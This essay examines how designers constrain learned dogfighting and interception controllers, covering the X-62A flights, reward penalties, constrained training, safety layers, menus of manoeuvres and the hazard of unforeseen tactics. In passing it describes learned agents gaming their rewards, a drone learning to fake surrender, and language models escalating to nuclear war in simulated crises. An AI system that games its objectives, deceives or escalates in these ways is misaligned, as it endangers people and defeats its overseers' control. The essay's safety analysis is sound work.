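Designers who cannot predict a controller's tactics can still rule some of them out with *constraints*. These are limits on behaviour, such as a minimum altitude, that designers set separately from the reward for achieving the end. They are hardest to enforce when breaking them would help the controller win. The main public test of whether a learned dogfighting controller can keep to such limits is a series of flights by the X-62A in 2022 and 2023.

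### The X-62A flights

The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme that had also run the AlphaDogfight Trials. Defense News reports that developers had not trained the agents in ACE's early simulations to follow combat training rules or to avoid breaking the jet. The developers added structural limits before the live flights began, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

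In December 2022, four developers flew their agents on the X-62A against simulated adversaries. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from simulation. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that the jet had made 21 test flights by September 2023, and that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over those flights.

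For two weeks that September the X-62A fought a crewed F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres and working up to nose-to-nose passes. In those passes the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, presumably their closing speed. A programme official said there were "no violations of the training rules" in the campaign, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. The safety pilots never had to take over.

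This is evidence that a learned dogfighter can follow human rules, but 21 flights is a small sample. Even if the same controller had flown all of them, its true rate of violations could be as high as one flight in seven. The software also changed almost daily, so the record is mostly evidence for a process in which engineers watch each flight and fix the problems they see. The closest reported pass was at 2,000 feet, twice the minimum separation that Shield AI lists for its agents, so the flights may not have tested that limit very hard.

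The jet also had a second safeguard, a system of "safety trips" from the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the agent, steadies the jet and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that after a trip things "still look like they're going bad initially". DARPA and the Air Force did not say in their announcements how often the system disengaged the agent.

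Officials also withheld the win-loss record, citing national security, so nobody outside the programme can work out how much the rules reduced the agents' combat performance. Compliance alone doesn't show success, because a controller that fled from every opponent would also have broken no training rules. In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, Colonel James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, defined trust as achieving the objectives of a dogfight while complying with codified norms. He added that some of the agents' behaviour had differed from what the team expected. His standard allows for surprising means, but applying it requires evidence of both success and compliance, and only the evidence of compliance is public.

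According to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, Valpiani was also concerned that there was no civil or military route for certifying machine learning in flight-critical systems, partly because its reasoning can be opaque. The flights could go ahead because the safety trips didn't depend on the agents. Gray told The Air Current that each test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

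Later programmes have added little public evidence on compliance. Aerospace America reports that in the missile-evasion flights of 2025 the crew took back control whenever an agent exceeded its safety parameters, but it does not say how often this happened. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School ran HAVE HOLIDAYS, a test of "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes the test but gives no results. When DARPA announced the VENOM flights in July, Valpiani said "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

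### Penalties in the reward

The simplest way to discourage a behaviour is to subtract points for it. Suppose a controller can fight in two styles. The careful style wins 90% of fights and always keeps its distance. The close style wins 95% but passes too near the opponent in 2% of fights. If the controller earns 1 point for a win and loses k points for passing too near, the careful style averages 0.90 and the close style averages 0.95 − 0.02k.

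The close style scores higher whenever the penalty k is below 2.5, so with a penalty of 2, training favours it and the violations continue. Raising the penalty to 3 makes training favour the careful style, which lowers the win rate by five percentage points. If a stronger opponent made the close style worth ten points instead of five, the break-even penalty would rise to 5, so a penalty of 3 would no longer be enough.

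A penalty therefore won't reliably prevent a violation that brings a larger reward, and the designer usually has to guess the size of the penalty, train the controller, count the violations and try again. Scoring can also discourage a whole kind of attack. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained simulated jets that lost 5 points for crashing or being shot down. For the policy that specialised in attacking, a kill earned between 1 and 10 points, with more for attacks from behind. Ignoring the smaller terms, an attack worth 10 points gains points on average if it has more than a one-in-three chance of ending in a kill instead of a loss. An attack worth 1 point needs more than a five-in-six chance. The formula allows attacks from the front but makes them worthwhile only when success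 is very likely.

Setting the penalty too high causes other problems. The net-carrying drone that lost 30 points for leaving its arena stayed away from the walls, and its target learned to fly near them.

### Constrained training

In constrained training, the designer chooses an acceptable rate of violations instead of a price. A separate *cost function* records violations, for example 1 for each pass that comes too close and 0 otherwise. Training then has to solve this problem:

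maximise J, subject to C ≤ b

J is the expected total reward of an episode, as before, C is the expected total cost, and b is the cap. The usual way to solve it is the *Lagrangian method*, which combines the two quantities into one score:

J − λ(C − b)

Here λ is a price that the algorithm adjusts by itself. It repeats two steps:

1. Improve the policy's score at the current price.
2. Change the price to λ + η(C − b), or to zero if that is negative. The step size η controls how fast the price moves.

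If violations exceed the cap, the price rises. If they are below the cap, it falls.

With a cap of 0.01 on the violation rate, a step size of 10 and a starting penalty of zero per violation, the close fighting style scores higher than the careful one at first. Its violation rate is 0.02, so each round adds 10 × (0.02 − 0.01), or 0.1, to the penalty. After about 25 rounds the penalty passes 2.5 and the careful style takes over. The careful style commits no violations, so the penalty drops and the close style returns. A policy that settles between the two uses each style in half of its fights, wins 92.5% of them and commits violations in 1%.

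The cap has lowered the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and a cap of zero would have lowered it by 5. But the best policy under the cap uses the whole allowance. A designer who chose 1% as the most violations they could tolerate will tend to get 1%, because a policy with fewer violations would win less often.

An average limit of 0.01 collisions per sortie is alarming because it allows ten collisions in a thousand sorties. At that rate, a force flying 20 sorties a day would have one every five days on average.

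The cap also doesn't control where the collisions happen. If 95% of sorties are in open sky with no collisions, and the other 5% are in crowded formations where one sortie in five ends in a collision, the average is exactly 0.01 collisions per sortie. The controller meets its limit, even though it is too dangerous to fly in crowded formations.

Discounting creates a more technical problem. Many algorithms give less weight to later costs, just as they do to later rewards. With ten decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.999, a collision two minutes into the flight counts as only 0.30 of a collision. If all the collisions happened at that point, a cap of 0.01 on the discounted cost would permit 3.3 collisions per hundred sorties. Designers can avoid this by leaving costs undiscounted.

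Designers can lower the cap on collisions to one in a million sorties. Showing that a controller meets this cap would take about three million simulated sorties without a collision, and collisions would rarely occur in training for the controller to learn from. Capping near misses is usually more practical because they are common enough to learn from. Even then, the cap applies to an average over the simulator's conditions, and an enemy may create conditions that the simulator did not include.

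### A separate safety layer

A safety layer sits between the policy and the aircraft. It checks each command, passes on the safe ones, and blocks or replaces the rest. The layer can be hand-written software, which engineers can analyse without understanding the policy.

The best-known example in service is automatic ground-collision avoidance, which protects pilots who lose consciousness or become disoriented. It compares the jet's predicted path with the terrain and, if the two intersect, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The timing depends on how much height the recovery needs. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 800 feet per second loses 400 feet during a one-second roll and about 650 more in a 5 g pull-up, so the system has to act at least 1,050 feet above the ground. Until then, the pilot can fly any manoeuvre.

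Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler version that they flew on the X-62A in September 2024. It doesn't switch suddenly from the pilot to the recovery manoeuvre but blends the two:

command = (1 − w) × requested command + w × recovery command, where w = e^(−βh)

The recovery is a level 180-degree turn. Many times a second, the software predicts what would happen if the turn began now and finds h, the smallest safety margin along the way. The constant β sets how early the system steps in. If an engineer chose β so that the recovery got 50% of the control at a margin of 500 feet, the recovery would get 25% at 1,000 feet, 6% at 2,000 feet and 100% at zero.

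The test pilots tried to break the limits. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, the system kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and stopped it from crossing a virtual fence. It also limited the g-load to between 0.2 and 4 g. The measured load overshot this range by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in more complicated ways than the simple model did.

The system had some drawbacks in performance. It became active well above the altitude floor, the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit, and the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. Singletary and colleagues do not measure how this would affect a fight, but a fighter that slows down suddenly is easier to shoot. An opponent who knows about a floor can also exploit it, as Banger tried to do in the AlphaDogfight final.

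It matters more that the system supervised a human, not a learned policy, and that it did not enforce separation from other aircraft, which Singletary and colleagues leave to future work. Separation is harder than ground avoidance because another aircraft can turn towards the jet. The layer has to predict what the other pilot will do, or assume the worst and step in so early that dogfighting becomes difficult. Tests of a safety layer around a learned controller have gone further in simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put one around a reinforcement-learned controller in a model of the X-62A, and it kept within its constraints after the researchers had tuned it.

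Designers who have a trusted layer may worry less about what the policy has learned. A safety analysis for a planned flight test, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), lists safety constraints in training as "desirable but not required". This is reasonable for safety but can harm the mission, because a policy that never trained with the layer may keep steering into a limit, and its tactics may fail whenever the layer replaces a command. Training with the layer helps, though the policy may then learn to depend on it.

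### A restricted repertoire

Designers can also let the policy choose only from a fixed set of options. Selmonaj and colleagues gave each simulated jet three flying policies: attack, defend, and engage, which gets behind an enemy. A "commander" network chooses among them and can choose again after at most 15 steps. The researchers kept the set small because the three policies reflect core tactical manoeuvres in real engagements, where they write that pilots favour simplicity and robustness over an overly diverse set of actions. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version by the same group that had only two policies, "fight" and "escape".

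The menu did not seem to hurt performance. Teams with it won 90% of three-against-three fights and 83% of ten-against-ten fights, while a single policy without a menu won none. The comparison doesn't isolate the menu's effect, because the single policy also lacked the teams' step-by-step training. Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that fixed flying policies may adapt poorly to new situations.

Restricting a controller to a menu of options makes its next choice easier to forecast. With three options, the uncertainty about that choice cannot exceed log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In the three-against-three fights, the jets chose attack 76% of the time, engage 20% and defend 4%, so the uncertainty falls to 0.95 bits for a forecaster who knows those averages. But 20 choices in a row can still form about 3.5 billion different sequences.

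The menu also doesn't determine how the jet carries out each item. "Attack" is a learned policy that controls the stick and throttle, and it may contain tactics nobody expected. Pope and colleagues also used a menu of three, and two of its items turned out to include head-on attacks. A stricter menu would contain only scripted manoeuvres that pilots had already flown and approved. Surprises would then come only from their order and timing, but the controller would lose most of its ability to improvise.

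A looser alternative is to keep the policy close to human play. Designers train a model on recordings of human pilots, then subtract points according to how far the policy's choices differ from the model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = p₁ log₂(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log₂(p₂/q₂) + …

The p's are the policy's probabilities for each action, and the q's are the human model's. If humans choose one of two actions 1% of the time and the policy chooses it half the time, D is 2.3 bits. For a policy certain to play AlphaGo's move 37, D would be 13.3 bits, so a strong penalty on D would probably have prevented that move. D does not show whether a departure from human play is brilliant or dangerous. A tactic that wins often enough can also still be worth using despite the penalty.

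### Why forbidding one tactic may produce another

If designers forbid a tactic they dislike, training then optimizes for the highest score among the remaining tactics. Because similar tactics tend to earn similar rewards and training changes a policy in small steps, the controller may well end up using the most similar tactic that the rule still allows.

The American ban on head-on gun attacks begins at an aspect of 135 degrees, so an attack from 134 degrees is legal. If both aircraft fly at 800 feet per second, they close at 1,600 feet per second head-on and at about 1,360 from 134 degrees, which is 85% of the head-on speed. A sensible human pilot knows what the rule is for and stays well away from the boundary. Training doesn't reward a policy for leaving a margin unless someone adds that to the reward function.

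Lenat's second Traveller win, with a different fleet after the ban on repairs, is a real case of substitution, though a less close one.

A rule that targets the harm is harder to get around than one that targets a tactic. A minimum separation of 1,000 feet applies to every attack, from any direction, including attacks nobody has thought of. It is also easy to write, because the simulator already knows both positions and only has to calculate the distance between them. The same is true of altitude and g-load. The 0.2 g lower limit in Singletary and colleagues' tests would have blocked the strange outside turn that an X-62A agent flew a year later, even though nobody had that turn in mind. (It would have done so even if the turn was an excellent way to dodge a missile.)

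Deception is much harder to limit. A designer who discovers that the drone fakes surrender by lowering its wheels could forbid this in combat, but the drone might then learn to fly slowly and rock its wings instead. A general rule would have to refer to the enemy pilot's beliefs, which no sensor measures. The designer could add a model of those beliefs to the simulator and penalise false ones, but training would then favour any deception that the model did not capture.

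Provocation has the same problem. A fast turn towards a border may look routine one week and like the start of an attack another week, depending on news the simulator doesn't include. Designers can set a measurable rule, such as no flight within 20 miles of the border, but it would block many harmless flights and allow a provocative one at 21 miles.

### What each method makes predictable

| Method | What becomes more predictable | What it leaves open |
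|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Violations become rarer as the price rises | How many remain, until someone counts them |
| Constrained training | The average rate of violations in the simulator | Which flights contain them, and the rate in other conditions |
| Safety layer | A measured quantity stays within its limit, if the layer's model is accurate enough | Every tactic inside the limits, and any rule that sensors cannot check |
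| Restricted repertoire | The kinds of manoeuvre the controller can use | Their order and timing, and how the controller flies any that it has learned |

The safety layer gives the strongest assurance for altitude, g-load and fixed boundaries, and it is the only one of the four methods that doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. Penalties or constrained training are still useful alongside it, because the layer will rarely interrupt the tactics of a policy that seldom approaches a limit. A strict menu of approved manoeuvres offers some protection against deception and provocation, but the controller can still mislead or alarm someone by using an approved manoeuvre at the wrong moment. Someone who understands how the other side will interpret the flight therefore still has to review the recordings.

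## The case that unforeseen tactics are a distinct hazard

Limits on altitude and separation work because software can measure both. Some means are unacceptable for reasons that software cannot measure, such as how they look to a foreign captain who is deciding whether to shoot. The argument that unforeseen tactics are a hazard of their own kind, and more than a sign of poor engineering, has four premises:

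1. The means matter apart from the end, because they affect who is in danger and what an adversary infers.
2. Designers cannot list every unacceptable means beforehand.
3. Training favours an unlisted means whenever it raises the reward.
4. Tests that count successes do not show which means the controller used.

If all of this is true, a controller can pass its tests and keep succeeding in service, yet sometimes do something its commander would have forbidden.

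### How a good interception can look like an attack

The jet that leads missiles towards a town shows how a tactic can endanger people. A tactic can also change what an adversary believes, which matters most when two armed forces face each other but are not yet at war.

Suppose a destroyer launches a surveillance drone towards a rival fleet, and the fleet sends a learned interceptor to catch it. The interceptor sometimes catches drones from behind, so it flies past the drone, towards the destroyer, before turning back. At 250 metres per second, it covers 10 kilometres in 40 seconds. Seeing it turn would reassure the destroyer's crew, but during those 40 seconds they see only a fast aircraft coming straight at them.

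Suppose the crew initially put the chance that an approaching aircraft is attacking at 1%. They believe an attacker would fly like this 90% of the time, and a harmless aircraft 1% of the time. After seeing the manoeuvre, they should put the chance of an attack at 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or 48%. If harmless interceptors flew this way on 20% of their flights, and the crew knew it, the figure would be only about 4%. The manoeuvre is alarming largely because harmless aircraft rarely perform it. A navy could make it less alarming by announcing it in advance, but that would also help an enemy counter it.

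Thomas Shugart, a retired submarine commander, examines encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed craft in *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. He concedes that few major wars have started with an accidental clash between ships or aircraft. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane. The Chinese pilot died and China detained the American crew (Breaking Defense, *Avoiding accidental armageddon*), but the two countries did not go to war. In 2023 a Russian aircraft hit an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and brought it down, and again no war followed.

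The second Gulf of Tonkin incident, in 1964, supports the argument better. In bad weather, false radar returns led American forces to believe that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking, and the United States escalated in response, though the attack had apparently never happened. But Shugart writes that the defence secretary appears to have lied to Congress to further his own agenda, so misperception was only part of the cause.

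A single misread manoeuvre is therefore unlikely to start a war. But Shugart thinks the risk between the United States and China could be significantly higher than history suggests. Missile warfare at sea strongly favours whoever attacks first, and when he wrote, the two armed forces were not using crisis communication links like those Washington and Moscow had during the Cold War.

### The RAND wargame

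Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND explored such a crisis in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Their wargame was set in a future where China dominates East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance it, and all sides have AI and autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese nonprofit, describes the sequence of moves.

| Move | What followed |
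|---|---|
| A US cyberattack cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system | Little effect, because the carrier was not very modern |
| Japan and the US set their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous during an exercise | China watches |
| China's AI sends a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port | The Americans are bewildered, and the blockade fails |
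| China begins unrestricted submarine operations and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship is sunk | Japan and the US send anti-submarine forces |
| China shoots down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft | Japan and the US sink a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths |
| China fires missiles at the Japanese and US fleets | The fleets withdraw with casualties, and China declares victory |

RAND concluded that the autonomous systems' speed had led to inadvertent escalation. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said that the machines escalated "in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between adversaries, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

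According to the Sasakawa account, RAND also judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. But the first arrangement had a military disadvantage, because it left China in control of when to escalate.

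The one-ship blockade is the game's clearest example of a tactic that nobody on the other side understood, but it did not lead directly to any shooting. The shooting came from attacks that anyone could recognise, which players may have found easier to order because the first targets had no crew. The game is therefore only modest evidence about misread manoeuvres, and better evidence that low-stakes attacks on uncrewed craft can draw people into a conflict.

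It was also a single game, which RAND calls exploratory, and different players might have made different choices. Neither China nor the United States had deployed such systems on a large scale, so the machines' behaviour in the game had to come from people's ideas about them rather than from a trained policy.

### Two controllers that have never met

In a real crisis, each side might use a learned controller that it had trained without access to the other's. Training usually doesn't prepare a controller for this. Selmonaj and colleagues, for example, draw the opponents in their air combat simulations from policies that their own system has learned. The commander network trains against opponents that attack 40% of the time, engage 40% and defend 20%, but never against another team's software or an aircraft on a routine patrol.

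Separately trained agents did meet in the AlphaDogfight Trials, but in those fights one side's gain was the other's loss. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how AI systems can fail when they interact, explains why this matters. In a two-player contest of this kind, some strategies guarantee a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. In a standoff, both sides lose if an accident starts a war, and they may have many incompatible ways of avoiding one. Two drivers are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but not if they follow different rules.

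The survey includes a small driving experiment. Researchers trained one language model to yield to emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, following an Indian convention. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while untrained models failed in 2 of 40. The researchers built in the conflict, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often such conflicts arise on their own.

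Drone racing provides stronger evidence. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained four drones together until they almost never collided. Each drone had settled on a racing line that fitted the other three. When the researchers raced each policy against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the course on average. Policies that had trained against a varied league of opponents completed about 90%.

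Some learned agents perform well with agents they did not train with. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five separate training runs did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. But the runs used the same method and differed only in their random starting points. Controllers from two rival air forces would also differ in their simulators, rewards and aircraft.

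Two controllers can escalate an encounter even if neither does so in its own tests. Suppose each responds to an approach by moving one and a half times as far towards the other aircraft as that aircraft has just moved, and its developers have tested it only against a script that moves half as far. If the controller starts by moving 100 metres closer, the script moves 50, the controller 75 and the script 38, so the encounter dies down. When two of these controllers meet, the moves are 100, 150, 225 and 338 metres, and the sixth response is more than a kilometre, even though both controllers could have passed every test. Real aircraft would not respond so neatly.

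Some analysts fear that fast interactions of this kind could cause "flash wars", and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses their work. The name recalls the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped to send American share prices down sharply within minutes. Exchanges can suspend trading, but nobody has the authority to order two navies to stop fighting.

Researchers have tested language models against each other in crises more directly than they have tested flight controllers. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne's study of simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war without choosing it. It had chosen levels 725 and 950 on an escalation scale that ended at 1,000, which left very little room for an accident. A rule that the game's designer had included to simulate accidents then raised both choices to 1,000.

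### Why nobody can finish the list

RAND's Wong recalls the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that people, however intelligent, can't list the things that have not occurred to them. Designers of a learned controller have this problem when they try to write down every means they would object to.

Even in road traffic, where most rules are written down, a reward can omit obvious considerations. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies that their developers eventually want to use in real traffic in Tartu, Estonia. The policies did not yield at stop lines or crosswalks, and they gamed their reward at traffic lights. The researchers suggest adding terms to the reward, such as a penalty for driving past pedestrians who are waiting to cross. Larger models might also help, since theirs were about a tenth of the size of a leading one. A reward for a standoff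 at sea would be harder to specify, because no written code covers everything a captain might find threatening.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, makes the much stronger claim that nobody can consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than any person, for much the same reason that Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves. He adds that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority are unsafe.

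That reasoning applies poorly to a flight controller, because an engineer can run a copy of the policy in a simulator. "The great majority" also has no clear meaning when there are infinitely many paths, and over empty sea most routes to an intruder would harm nobody. But the hazard argument depends only on Yampolskiy's weaker point that some paths are unsafe and nobody can check them all, which is hard to dispute.

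General limits such as a minimum separation solve part of the problem, but designers still have to recognise provocation and deception case by case.

### What training keeps and what tests miss

Suppose a controller uses a provocative route in 2% of its interceptions, and the route earns slightly more reward than the others, so that each round of training raises the odds of using it by 1%. After about 390 rounds, the controller would use it half the time. If the route earned slightly less reward than the others, the odds would shrink instead.

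The third premise therefore nearly describes what training does, although training can favour a tactic only after the controller has tried it. The premise is also slightly stronger than the argument requires, since a provocative tactic that earns no extra reward can persist just because nothing penalises it.

The drone races show how this can mislead a tester. Geles and colleagues ran 64,000 simulated four-drone races with policies from several kinds of training. A tester who counted only first places would have chosen the policies that had learned to fly alone, which also had the fastest average lap, 4.93 seconds. But those policies crashed the most and failed to finish most of their races. When four copies of one such policy raced each other, the chance of a collision at the first gate was 85%. The league-trained policies were only 0.03 seconds slower per lap and finished far more often.

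Testers can record failures as well as successes. Geles and colleagues, for example, recorded each crash and its cause. The fourth premise criticizes one common measure, and better records would answer much of that criticism. Escalation is harder to test. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no method yet exists for verifying whether an advanced AI model's military decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation. Its evidence comes mainly from language models, but anyone testing a flight controller would also need to know how an adversary will react.

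### One success in fifty

To see whether unforeseen tactics are a distinct hazard, suppose the fleet commander has carefully written the interceptor's objective. It must catch every surveillance drone before the drone comes within 10 kilometres of the fleet, without being lost or entering the rival's airspace. The reward function expresses this exactly, and the commander has read it and agreed. The policy succeeds every time. In 49 interceptions out of 50, the interceptor meets the drone from the front or the side. In the remaining one, it flies at the destroyer first, which the commander would have forbidden.

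Over 100 interceptions, the chance of at least one run at the destroyer is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The success rate remains 100%.

The commander wanted the result and got it, whereas in specification gaming the designer usually looks at the result and rejects it, as with the boat that never finished its race. A critic can reply that the objective was still badly specified, because the commander's real objective included an unstated limit, "and don't frighten the destroyer". This reply is impossible to refute, because any objection to a means can be rewritten as part of the end. But by that standard hardly anyone has ever specified an objective well, since people discover some of their limits only when they see something cross them. Before seeing the tactic, the commander had only a disposition to object to it, which nobody could have copied into the reward function.

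Some evidence supports this reduction. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had language models play two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. The models found ways out of the crisis in the first two set-ups, even after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The change of objective apparently mattered more than the new weapons, although League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot rule out other explanations. Their objective also more or less invited escalation, unlike the fleet commander's.

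The objection that this hazard is only inadequate testing is partly right. If testers record every route, 149 interceptions give them a 95% chance of seeing the run at the destroyer at least once, and that many are easy to simulate. But a tester has to recognise the run as a problem, and the simulator has to contain a destroyer. If it contains only the drone, the recordings will show an efficient turn over empty water. Better testing would reduce the hazard, but only if the testers include someone who knows how the route looks from the destroyer.

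Human pilots also improvise, and the collision of 2001 required no AI. If human pilots ran at the destroyer as often as the interceptor does, each run would begin just as dangerously, but what happened next might differ. A pilot who notices that the destroyer's radar has locked on can turn away or answer the radio even if nobody planned for it, while the interceptor will do so only if its training or its engineers have provided for it. Afterwards, a government can say that one pilot made a mistake, but if the whole fleet runs the same policy, its rival should expect the manoeuvre again.

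The unstated limit therefore explains what went wrong, but it doesn't help anyone find the problem beforehand. The hazard is distinct in this practical sense. It can persist even when the success rate is perfect and the designers have written down everything they knew they wanted.

This agrees with the definition of the predictability problem in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022). That definition concerns how far people can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", and it covers correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones. The fiftieth interception is an unpredicted correct outcome, so a definition based on errors would exclude it.

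Unpredictability is still a poor measure of the danger. A forecaster who knows the odds has only 0.14 bits of uncertainty about whether the interceptor will run at the destroyer. A controller that chooses evenly among ten harmless manoeuvres leaves the forecaster with 3.32 bits, so it is far harder to predict, but it is also much safer. The interceptor is dangerous because it has a rare tactic that somebody would forbid and nobody has examined.

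People who think predictable effects are enough have a good reply to the thought experiment. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes research into anticipating indicators such as performance and safety, which need not involve forecasting every action. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, whom Yampolskiy quotes, likewise suggest that people may be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter agent without predicting its exact actions. On this view, the destroyer crew's alarm is another effect to predict. A commander who knows that one interception in 50 will cause it can decide whether to accept that risk without knowing which interception it will be.

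That seems right, but the forecast can include the run at the destroyer only once somebody has seen it or thought of it. The same is true of the missiles led towards a town.

### How the hazard depends on the setting

| Setting | Who an unforeseen means might endanger | What an adversary might misread | Size of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence at sea | Nearby ships and aircraft | Very little | Small |
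| Air combat far from civilians | Friendly pilots | Little, once both sides are fighting | Usually small |
| Ground combat in a city | Residents, in almost any direction | Surrender, retreat or the purpose of an advance | Large |
| Standoff before war | Few people at first | Almost any approach | Large |

A ship's defences have seconds to stop a missile and only a few useful ways of doing it. Navies have used semi-autonomous systems such as Aegis for decades, and in the RAND game China merely watched when Japan and the United States made their systems fully autonomous. The worst likely mistake is shooting down an airliner, which would be an error in choosing the target rather than an unforeseen tactic.

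In air combat over open sea, the enemy already assumes that an approaching fighter is attacking, and designers can measure and limit separation from friendly aircraft. New tactics are also most useful here, so the hazard is a weak reason to give them up. It would be a stronger reason if the fight moved towards a nuclear base, where the defenders might mistake an unexpected turn for the start of a strike on the base.

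Cities are different because much of what matters is close by and hard to specify. In 2024 a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants in a field near Bakhmut, Ukraine, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. The Ukrainian manufacturer said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". That very predictable end may be acceptable in a field that contains only soldiers, but in a street it would mean killing anyone who lived there. A controller that learned to attack more selectively would still have to choose which walls to fly behind, which doors to wait at and when to strike, and each choice could endanger different residents.

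A new tactic has less benefit in a standoff because there is no battle to win. Uncrewed craft can make a standoff safer in one respect, by letting governments respond without risking lives, which CNAS describes as a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. This works only if the other side can tell such a response from a full step up the ladder. Experts who played through a South China Sea crisis for the same project concluded that the United States should adopt clear rules for its uncrewed craft even if China refused to do so.

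Such rules would have to cover behaviour that the other side can see. Shugart notes that an adversary can check where an uncrewed aircraft is and how fast it is moving, but probably not whether software is flying it or what it will do if something comes close. The destroyer's crew can't read the interceptor's reward function or its test results, so in those 40 seconds they can judge it only by its route.
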